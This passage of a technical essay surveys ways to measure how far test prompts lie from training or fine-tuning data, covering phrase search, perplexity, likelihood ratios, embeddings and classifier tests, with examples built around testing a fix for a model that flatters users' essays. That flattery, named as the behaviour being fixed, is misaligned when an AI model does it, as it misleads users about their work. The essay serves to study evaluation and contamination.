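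*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the text and its index together to 44% of the text's original size, which made it possible to index 46 terabytes of web text. Searches are slower, taking from under half a second for a short phrase to 25 seconds for a long one in the largest corpus. That is still practical for a tester with a few hundred prompts.

### What a normal amount of novelty looks like

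A novelty score needs a baseline, because new human writing also contains many phrases that don't appear in any training corpus. Merrill and colleagues built Rusty-DAWG to compare the novelty of model-generated and human text. They generated 500 documents with Pythia-12B, checked their n-grams against the Pile, and did the same for Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected.

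The model's text was slightly more novel than the human text in short phrases and less novel in long ones. In the model's text, 8% of token pairs were new, compared with 5% in the human text. For runs of ten tokens, the figures were 93% and 98%. Larger models copied more, and so did models restricted to their most probable words. When Pythia always chose the most probable token, only 69% of its runs of ten were new.

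These results concern text written by models from 2023, but the human baseline is useful for judging test prompts. If 98% of the ten-token runs in ordinary new writing are absent from the Pile, a prompt with no ten-token match is not unusual. Almost any pair of tokens, however, will match. *Infini-gram* reports a similar result for held-out human text. For the median token, the six tokens before it also appear in the same order in the Pile's training set.

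Merrill and colleagues first tried the Pile's own validation set as the human baseline, but had to abandon it because a quarter of its documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training set, which should almost never happen by chance. A developer who holds back part of its fix data as a "new" test set could have the same problem.

Merrill and colleagues also found that, for phrases longer than ten tokens, Pythia's loss on the last token was about half as large when the training data contained the whole phrase as when it contained only the part before the last token. They acknowledge that phrases in the training data may be easier to complete for other reasons. Loss on the next token is also very different from a measure of whether a model reviews an essay honestly.

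Later work has mostly asked whether phrase novelty measures real novelty. Nonsense scores as highly novel because nobody has written it before, so *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines the count with a rating of quality. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues had 26 professional writers judge expressions in stories by people and by two OLMo models. The writers were more likely to find an expression creative if its wording was rarer, but they still judged expressions in the most novel quarter by wording to be not creative about 91% of the time. About a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer found creative had below-average novelty, such as "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

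That study concerns creativity, which also requires an expression to make sense, so the 91% is not an error rate for measuring distance. Still, the result suggests that a tester who picks the prompts with the rarest wording will collect many that are merely awkward.

### Tracing a response to its training data

In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) extended the suffix array to search the whole training data of a deployed model while the user waits. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this is 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The system highlights the longest stretches of a model's response that occur word for word in the training data, which takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

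The search is fast because the list is sorted. If the text from some position onwards does not occur in the corpus, the search still ends where that text would have been in the list. One of the two entries next to that place must share the longest opening with the text, so a single search finds the longest match. Liu and colleagues then multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each matching stretch and keep the stretches with the lowest products. This led to more relevant documents than keeping the longest stretches. A tester could run the same search on a test prompt, and would have good reason to rank the matches the same way.

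Small edits can defeat exact matching, though. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the renaming broke the match into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. For a test like R, renaming a few functions in the repository would make the code look new without changing what it does.

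### Letting similar words match

Soft matching allows a word to count as a match for a similar one. SoftMatcha 2, which Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, describe, represents each word by an embedding. It compares two phrases of equal length word by word. If *c*ᵢ is the similarity of the *i*th pair of words, with 1 meaning identical, the similarity of the phrases is

1 − log_β ( Σ (β^(1 − *c*ᵢ) − 1) + 1 ), with β = 10,000.

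The similarity of two phrases is close to the lowest of their word similarities, but the other words still have some effect. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" have 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have 0.62. An inserted or missing word multiplies the score by a penalty, which is mild for uninformative words such as "the" and "of".

Each added word multiplies the number of possible substitutions. To search for "olympics gold medal", the program lists the words similar to "olympics" and keeps only those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each with words similar to "gold", drops every pair that the corpus does not contain, and repeats the step for "medal". Most combinations of similar words never occur in real text, so the list stays manageable. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

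Yoneda and colleagues used the method to look for questions from seven benchmarks in that corpus. They split each question into runs of ten tokens and flagged it if at least 80% of the runs had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Soft matching flagged another 36. The researchers read all 36 and found that 29 were real cases of contamination.

Eighteen of these had small changes in wording or punctuation, and the other 11 used the same template with different details. For example, one benchmark question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The corpus contained the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. Learning from this page would have helped a model answer the question, but an exact search could not find the page.

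The increase from 338 to 367 confirmed or exactly matched questions is modest. The method compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". In test P it could pair "believe" with "think", but not "look over" with "review" or "handed in" with "submit", so it would miss most of the paraphrase. Test Q would probably remain close, because "not" is a common word and the penalty for inserting it is likely to be small. Phrase-based filters, exact or soft, therefore miss many semantic duplicates, which are training examples that cover what a test item tests but share little of its wording.

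### Comparing word frequencies

Unigram cross-entropy ignores phrases altogether and compares how often each word occurs in two collections. Let *t*(*w*) be the frequency of word *w* in the test set and *r*(*w*) its frequency in the reference sample. Then

UCE = −Σ *t*(*w*) log *r*(*w*), summed over the words in the test set.

The value is high when words that are common in the test set are rare in the reference. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two word distributions plus a term that depends only on the test set, so for a fixed test set, both measures rank reference samples in the same order.

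Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested whether this crude measure predicts how well a model performs. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on different web corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, the corpus with the lower cross-entropy produced the more accurate model. But each comparison involved only three or four corpora, which also differed in quality and subject matter.

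A second experiment removed most of that confounding. Kim and colleagues ranked the documents of one corpus, DCLM, by how much each helped match the word frequencies of seven benchmarks. They trained models on the best 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of documents and on the whole corpus, using 70 billion tokens each time. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost linearly as cross-entropy fell, by about 14 percentage points per bit (a correlation of −0.997 over the five settings). Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

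In a second corpus, FineWeb-Edu, the gain was about 8 points per bit, so a tester would need to calibrate for the corpus before converting cross-entropy into expected accuracy. Leaked test questions account for little of the effect. When the researchers removed documents that shared 13-grams with the benchmarks and retrained, 3.4 of the original 4.1 points of improvement remained.

This is unusually good evidence that a measure of distance predicts something about a model, but it has limits. The benchmarks mostly score a model by which of several answers it gives the highest probability, and that score is closely tied to word frequencies. The measure failed to rank corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the relationship still holds after post-training, the stage at which a behavioural fix is made.

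For the flattery fix, unigram cross-entropy could show that a suite of coding tests uses a different vocabulary from a set of essay reviews. But a fix dataset is small and will lack many ordinary words, so the tester has to smooth its counts, and the result will partly depend on the smoothing method. The measure also isn't useful for Q, where the only change is one more common word.

### When to rely on the count

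A long match is strong evidence that the passage, or a copy of it, is in the corpus. Merrill and colleagues estimate that nearly all runs of 23 or more tokens in uncontaminated text should be absent from the corpus. The main exception is boilerplate, such as a 64-token run from a software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. If the files in test R carry that licence, the test will share a long passage with any corpus of code, so the tester should remove such passages before counting.

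Finding no match is much weaker evidence than finding one. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted the passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model could still recite up to 40% of the passages. They checked a random selection of these and found near-copies that the filter had missed. When they deleted everything that shared even a five-token run with a passage, the new model could still recite about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

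They then showed that a model can learn a text from copies that differ greatly from it in wording. They took a recent text that the models could not have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged copies, in some cases replacing about half of the tokens with random ones. The copies were designed to share no run of *n* tokens with the original, where *n* depended on the type of damage. After fine-tuning on the half-random copies, a model with only half a billion parameters could recite the original text. Natural training data rarely contains such artificial copies, but the data for a behavioural fix often contains many variations on one request. If the developer's fix data included a few hundred reworded pleas for approval of an essay, P could have a low overlap with each of them and still be very familiar to the model.

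## Using the probability a language model gives the text

Training a language model raises the probability it gives to its training text, so a test input with a low probability may be unlike that text. A tester who can run the model can compute this probability without seeing any training data, whereas counting phrases requires a corpus to search.

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*_T, it is

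perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) ), summed over the tokens.

Each term is the log probability of one token given the tokens before it, so the average is in nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

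Pretraining lowers the average of −log *p* over the training text, which amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model. Text typical of the training data should therefore have a low perplexity. Testers want to infer the converse, that text with a low perplexity resembles the training data, but this inference can fail badly.

### The likeliest outcome is not a typical one

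Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with 90 heads is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a 13% chance. The number of heads falls between 84 and 96 about 97% of the time.

| Run of 100 tosses | Average surprise per toss | Perplexity |
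|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 0.11 nats | 1.11 |
| 90 heads | 0.33 nats | 1.38 |
| 80 heads | 0.54 nats | 1.72 |

The all-heads run has the lowest perplexity of the three, so it looks the most familiar, even though it occurs only about once in 38,000 runs on average.

Repetitive and formulaic texts can have a high probability even when they are rare. If a prompt repeats "please review my essay" fifty times, a model can predict nearly every token after the first few repetitions, so the perplexity falls towards 1, though hardly anyone sends such a prompt. Short texts also tend to score higher if the tester uses the probability of the whole text, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens, but it is still lower for predictable text.

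### Outside data that score higher than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found this in image models. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured its average surprise per colour value. The surprise was 3.46 bits for new photographs from the same set, but only 2.39 bits for pictures of house numbers. For a model trained on pictures of clothing, the surprise was likewise lower for handwritten digits (1.83 bits) than for new pictures of clothing (2.96 bits).

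Three quite different kinds of model behaved this way. One of them, PixelCNN, generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text token by token. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference.

The effect did not occur in reverse, when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by noting that the two sets have similar average colours, but house numbers vary less around the average, so they "sit inside" the photographs. Fading the images towards grey raised their likelihood, and an image of a single colour had a surprise of only 0.59 bits. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also associates the problem with outside data that are "simpler" than the training set.

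Likelihood can fail just as badly on text. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used it to separate posts from online newsgroups, the familiar data, from sentences in film reviews. The AUROC was 0.008, meaning that the review sentence got the higher likelihood in more than 99% of pairs. They attribute this to length, because the newsgroup posts are much longer and the probability of a whole text falls as the text grows. Perplexity would have removed the effect of length, but texts with predictable wording would still have had an advantage.

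### Is the threshold wrong, or the model?

One explanation is that the model's probabilities may be sound, but a high probability doesn't show that an input resembles the training data. In a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie in a thin shell around it. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, the shell is about 55 standard deviations from the centre.

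The outcomes in the shell form the distribution's typical set, meaning those whose surprise is close to the average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing for membership of this set. For a batch of *M* inputs, the test computes

ε̂ = | −(1/*M*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₘ) − *H* |,

where *H* is the average surprise over the training data. It flags the batch if ε̂ is too large, whether the surprise is too high or too low. To set the limit, they drew many batches of the same size from held-out data and recorded how far their averages strayed from *H*. A test of this kind would object to 100 heads as strongly as to 80, since both lie 0.22 nats from the average.

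The test detected the outside images in several of the difficult cases, but its success on a given pair of datasets varied greatly with the kind of model. It can also miss unusual inputs whose surprise is average, such as ninety heads followed by ten tails.

In support of this explanation, the model trained on photographs never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though it assigned house numbers a high likelihood. But *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) questions the typical-set explanation and argues that detection fails because the models have estimated the true distribution badly.

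A toy experiment in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) shows how that could happen. The true distribution was known, and nearly all samples from it were typical under the trained models, but only about 40% of the models' own samples were typical under the true distribution. The models had spread some probability over places with no data, because the training objective penalises this only mildly, while it heavily penalises giving real data a low probability.

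These explanations are compatible, and a tester can conclude that high likelihood is poor evidence of familiarity without choosing between them. In the same paper, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove a more general result that matters more in practice: no method can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which outside data are relevant. For example, if a coin normally lands tails a tenth of the time, counting tails would expose a change in its bias, but not a coin that always gave nine heads and then a tail. A tester therefore has to decide what sort of difference matters before choosing a score.

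### Would perfect probabilities help?

If poor estimates were the whole problem, better models would eventually solve it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect model. Their argument concerns continuous data, such as lengths or brightnesses, for which a model gives a density rather than a probability. If an invertible function *f* rewrites the data, the density changes to

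*p*(*f*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) / |*f* ′(*x*)|

in one dimension. It rises where *f* squeezes points together and falls where *f* spreads them out.

If a square's side is equally likely to be any length up to one metre, all squares have the same probability density when described by side length. But when the same squares are described by area, one with a 10-centimetre side has ten times the density of one with a one-metre side. The large squares look unusual only because of the choice of description.

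Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable rewriting can give the points almost any ranking by density. Another kind of rewriting swaps the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Such changes can make the typicality test fail too. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density can identify anomalies only with prior assumptions, and that the choice of representation is one such assumption, usually left unstated.

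This proof does not apply directly to text, because a language model gives each sequence of tokens a probability, and replacing every sequence with a code number would leave its probability unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but point out that someone still has to decide which texts count as the same and how to divide them into units. They mention tokenization, reducing words to their dictionary forms, and the choice of language.

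Perplexity depends on how a text is divided into tokens, even when the probability of the text stays the same. *Jais 3* compares two Arabic tokenizers that use 1.86 and 4.17 tokens per word. If two models with those tokenizers gave an Arabic text the same probability, and the first model's perplexity was 20, the second's would be 3.8. Testers can compare such models by averaging the log-probability over characters or bytes instead of tokens.

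Wording causes a deeper problem, even with a single tokenizer. Suppose people have 100 equally common ways of asking for an essay review, while a software licence has only one standard opening, and all of these texts are 13 tokens long. If essay requests and licence openings are equally common overall, each wording of the request is a hundredth as probable as the licence opening. Its average loss is therefore 0.35 nats per token higher, and its perplexity about 42% higher. Even a perfect model would give these probabilities, because they measure how common each exact wording is, but the tester may want to know how familiar the request is.

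### What post-training does to perplexity

In the cases so far, the model was trained to match some body of text. Post-training weakens that connection. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more probable, whether or not they are common in any corpus, so the model's probabilities no longer estimate how often texts occur in the pretraining data or any other collection.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared models' perplexity on five collections of dialogue before and after post-training. For all six pairs of models with full results, post-training raised the perplexity of the human-written text in every collection. On Reddit threads, it rose from 10.7 to 13.4 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 13.3 to 86.0 for Qwen3-14B. The perplexity of Qwen3-14B's own comments fell from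 21.2 to 3.3.

Some of the increase on human text may come from the difference in prompts. Kang and colleagues gave the pretrained models a plain transcript, but told the post-trained models to continue the conversation as the user. The increase also varies with the text. For user messages from WildChat, Qwen3-14B's perplexity rose only from 3.8 to 6.4.

A tester who measures perplexity with the finished assistant therefore risks measuring how much a prompt sounds like the assistant. Prompts from a similar language model might get low perplexity for that reason alone, while an ordinary message from a hurried user might get high perplexity. A pretrained model avoids this distortion, but its perplexity reflects the pretraining corpus and gives no information about the fix data.

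### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Le Lan and Dinh consider density ratios more promising, which divide an input's density under one distribution by its density under another, called the background. Changing how the data are represented multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. However, someone has to choose the background, which means guessing what outside data look like. Using likelihood alone is equivalent to choosing a uniform background, in which every possible string of tokens is equally likely, but few testers need to distinguish their fix data from random strings.

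Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use the pretrained model as the background and a fine-tuned version of it as the model of the familiar data. Their score is the likelihood ratio

*S*(*x*) = *p*_base(*x*) / *p*_fine-tuned(*x*).

A low score means fine-tuning made the text more probable, so the text is probably close to the fine-tuning data. The base model stands in for everything people write outside the familiar domain. If both distributions were known exactly, this ratio would be the best possible test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

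In each experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the familiar data alone and then scored a mixture of familiar and outside texts. Some tests used two unrelated datasets. Others divided one dataset of user requests by type, for example by treating questions about the weather and restaurant bookings as outside data. The spam tests fine-tuned on legitimate messages only. These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2:

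| Familiar data | Outside data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Short inference problems (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| User requests (SNIPS) | Other types of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| User requests (CLINC150) | Requests outside its 150 types | 0.821 | 0.917 |
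| Legitimate emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The perfect scores for newsgroup posts are less impressive than they look, because several older methods also scored above 0.9 on these comparisons and the length of the posts may have helped the ratio. The score uses whole texts, so a small gain on each token adds up over a long post. Length cannot account for everything, though, because the ratio also separated the full film reviews perfectly, even though likelihood alone did not favour them. The tests on user requests are closer to a tester's problem. There the ratio did better than likelihood, but on CLINC150 it fell short of the 0.982 reached by a method that used the category labels of the familiar requests.

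For text messages, the ratio did worse than likelihood. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Both the fine-tuned model and the base model give such text a low probability, so the two effects largely cancel in the ratio.

The ratio may be unreliable for scoring prompts, because it performed poorly on questions. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.13 when distinguishing mathematics problems from general yes-or-no questions, far worse than guessing. The researchers attribute the failure to questions being short and uninformative. Another possible cause is that developers often fine-tune a model to predict only the answers, so the training doesn't directly make familiar questions more probable.

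They then had the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer. Using the probability of the answer given the question worked best for MetaMath, raising the AUROC from 0.13 to 0.75, but gave an AUROC as low as 0.005 for a model fine-tuned on law. Only the ratio computed from the answer without the question stayed above 0.5 throughout. A tester would have to use data of known origin to find out which version works before trusting any of them.

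### The ratio applied to P and R

To apply this to the flattery fix, let "base" mean the assistant just before the fix, not the pretrained model. Otherwise the ratio would reflect all the post-training in between. Suppose also that the fix trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the replies. The following averages are invented:

| Test | Log probability per token, base | After the fix | Change |
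|---|---|---|---|
| P, the paraphrase | −3.0 (perplexity 20.1) | −2.0 (7.4) | +1.0 |
| R, the coding task | −2.0 (perplexity 7.4) | −2.1 (8.2) | −0.1 |

R is the more familiar prompt by base perplexity, perhaps because reports about passing tests are common and use standard phrases. But the fix made P more probable and R slightly less so. Each prompt has 13 words, so if each word is one token, P became about 440,000 times as probable (*e*¹³), while R lost about three-quarters of its probability. The ratio therefore puts P near the fix data and R far from it, whereas the count of shared trigrams put both far from it.

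The average change can hide the change that matters in test Q, "I think it is not ready to submit." Suppose 11 of its 12 tokens each gain 1.0 nat and the word "not" loses 2.0 nats. The average change is still +0.75 nats, so Q looks almost as close to the fix data as P does. Listing the change for each token would show the drop at "not".

### What the ratio needs, and how style misleads it

To compute the ratio, a tester needs the weights of both models, or at least the probability each gives to every token of the test input. A developer has both models if it saved the one from just before the fix. Outsiders usually lack this access, since companies that sell access to a model may withhold the probabilities of tokens in the user's input and may withdraw the older version.

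The kind of training also matters. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared models before and after training to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's replies, so if the developer used it to make the fix, a change in a prompt's probability is at best a side effect, and a tester should not treat it as a measure of distance from the fix data.

Even after suitable training, the model may have learned only the style of the fix data. Suppose most of its prompts begin "Please review my" and end "I think it is ready to submit." Fine-tuning would then raise the probability of "Please review my parking permit. I think it is ready to renew", although this has little to do with flattering someone's work. The shared style would not raise the probability of Test R, even if the model had learned to report faults of every kind. In both cases, the ratio would correctly measure how fine-tuning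 changed the model's ability to predict the wording, but a tester could mistake this for how far the lesson generalizes.

A better background model can remove some of this effect. The developer could fine-tune a second copy of the original assistant on prompts in the same style about unrelated matters, and divide by that copy's probabilities instead. Gains due to style would then largely cancel. Changing the background made a large difference in the spam experiments, where the AUROC for text messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000 when Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the background model on examples of spam. Their method required examples of the outside data, whereas the style control needs only prompts that look like the fix data and ask for something else.

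## Comparing meanings with text embeddings

Test P and the item of fix data contain the same request but share almost no phrases. Comparing their embeddings is one way to detect this kind of similarity. An embedding is a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Most embedding models compute a vector for every token, then average the vectors or keep one. Developers train many of these models on pairs of texts with related meanings, so that the two texts in each pair get similar vectors.

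### From a text to a distance

A tester splits the reference sample into chunks short enough for the embedding model to read, embeds each chunk, and scales every vector to length one. The tester then embeds the test input in the same way and reports the distance from its vector to the *k*th-nearest chunk vector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) proposed this score for images, using vectors from inside a neural network.

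The raw distance has no natural scale, so the tester has to compare it with something. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a common solution, which is to compute the same distance for each item in the reference sample and sort the results. With 1,000 items and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance, and any input beyond it counts as outside. This threshold can mislead if the reference sample consists of light rewordings of a few prompts, because each item then has such close neighbours that the threshold is tiny and almost any new request exceeds it.

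Comparing an input with every chunk is slow for a large corpus, so search systems often use an index that finds most of the nearest vectors but may miss some. *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026) reports that the share of nearest vectors the index finds depends strongly on how the embeddings are distributed. As when searching only a sample of the corpus, missed neighbours can only make an input look further away than it is.

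### Cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (|*a*| |*b*|), where |*a*| is the length of *a*.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine similarity, so both measures give the same ranking from closest to farthest.

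Mahalanobis distance compares an input *x* with the whole reference sample. If μ is the average of the reference vectors and *C* is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, then

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − μ)].

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, computing the Mahalanobis distance means dividing each coordinate's difference from the average by that coordinate's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root. Even a small difference therefore adds a lot to the distance in a direction where the reference texts hardly vary.

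Suppose the reference vectors have two coordinates and centre on (5, 0), with standard deviations of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The two measures disagree about which of these inputs is closer to the centre:

| Input | Cosine similarity to the centre | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (8, 0) | 1.00 | 6 |
| B, at (5, 2) | 0.93 | 1 |

A points in the same direction as the centre but is six standard deviations out. B is at an angle to the centre, but many texts in the reference sample lie that far out in the same direction. Scaling all the vectors to length one would remove this disagreement. With hundreds of coordinates, however, the measures can also disagree about vectors of equal length, because cosine similarity ignores how much the reference sample varies in each direction.

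*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) found that Mahalanobis distance did far better than straight-line distance at spotting requests outside a dialogue system's domain. But Mahalanobis distance needs enough data to estimate the covariance matrix *C*. For vectors of 768 numbers, *C* has 295,296 distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the sample has fewer texts than the vectors have coordinates. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) avoids this problem by measuring only along the main directions of variation.

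Mahalanobis distance also treats the reference sample as a single cluster. If half the fix data concern essays and half concern business plans, the average may lie between the two groups. A text that resembles neither could land there and get a low Mahalanobis distance, even though its nearest neighbour is far away. For a fix dataset of a few hundred varied examples, the distance to the nearest neighbour is safer.

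### Comparing whole collections

Seegmiller and Preum used MAUVE to compare sets of user prompts, but it began as a way to compare a model's writing with human writing. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) wanted one number to capture both model text that people would rarely write and human text that the model fails to cover. They sort the embeddings of the model and human text into clusters, then record the share of each collection in each cluster.

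Suppose the fix data *P* are half about essays and half about business plans, while the test suite *Q* is all about essays. With one cluster for each subject, the shares are (0.5, 0.5) for *P* and (1, 0) for *Q*. The divergence KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is infinite, because *Q* has nothing in the second cluster. Pillutla and colleagues therefore compare each collection with a mixture of the two, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*. With λ = ½, *R* is (0.75, 0.25), so KL(*Q* ‖ *R*) is 0.29 and KL(*P* ‖ *R*) is 0.14. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the points

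( exp(−*c* KL(*Q* ‖ *R*)), exp(−*c* KL(*P* ‖ *R*)) )

trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. Identical collections score 1.

The constant *c* only sets the scale, but it changes the score considerably. In this example, MAUVE is 0.89 with *c* = 1 and 0.28 with *c* = 5. Pillutla and colleagues report that MAUVE can be highly robust to the choice of embedding model, clustering and scale. This supports comparing scores computed with the same settings, but a score reported without its settings means little.

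The classifier two-sample test, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), is easier to interpret. The tester labels each text by collection, shuffles the texts and splits them into two parts. The tester then trains a classifier on one part to tell the collections apart, measures its accuracy on the other part, and checks whether that accuracy is better than chance. The accuracy serves as the distance. If the two collections are the same size, 50% accuracy means that the classifier found no difference between them.

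If the collections come from the same source, the classifier's accuracy on *n* held-out texts varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). For 100 texts this is 5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 58% would occur by chance only 5% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would pass the 5% significance threshold 64% of the time with 100 held-out texts and 99% of the time with 400. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) argues that the method is unsuitable for small datasets because the texts used for training cannot also count towards the result. A suite of thirty honeypots is probably too small for this test.

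The classifier also gives a probability for each text, so the tester can see which test prompts are easiest to distinguish from the fix data. This check is important because the classifier can use any difference between the two sets, including ones unrelated to meaning. If every fix prompt ends with a full stop and no test prompt does, it can reach 100% accuracy from punctuation alone. A suite of essay requests in a new format and a suite of coding tasks could also look equally distant if the classifier reaches 100% on both. Experiments are needed to find out whether this accuracy or MAUVE predicts a model's performance.

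### A search for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to search Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates that phrase filters miss. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining and mid-training mixes and all of the post-training data. Embedding this text, about 260 gigabytes in total, took about two days on eight H100 data-centre graphics processors. They then compared every chunk of this text with every item from four benchmarks: MBPP (basic Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

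For the two coding benchmarks, they took 100 candidates per test item from the closest 0.1% of each training dataset. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate duplicated its test item, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs it had flagged. Among 128,408 pairs, fewer than 1% of those with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 but reached only 60–85% above 0.8.

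Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each dataset, as did 76% of CodeForces items. The closest match was itself a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP items but only 28% of CodeForces items, so checking only that match would have missed most of the contamination in CodeForces.

Many of the duplicates look different from the test item. In one MBPP problem, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In the matching training example, the task is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the same short program solves both. Pairs with different problem statements but the same algorithm made up 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of a sample of the MBPP ones.

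Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the confirmed pairs to see how many each would remove:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's: a shared string of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's: a shared 13-gram | 6.1% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.57% |

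The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered some of this data and removed the pairs they caught. But the phrase filters would still be unlikely to catch pairs like the binary string and the list of numbers.

The reliability of the counts depends on the judge. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the judge identified at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training task included the test task as a part or special case. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category as duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds.

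That conclusion is less secure for the share of items with *at least one* duplicate, because small error rates add up over many candidates. The judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs, so if its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 100 unrelated candidates 99% of the time. The larger model's recheck should remove many of these errors. About 40% of the candidates for MBPP were duplicates, far more than false positives alone would produce, so the finding that duplicates are widespread probably stands.

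### Near neighbours that taught nothing

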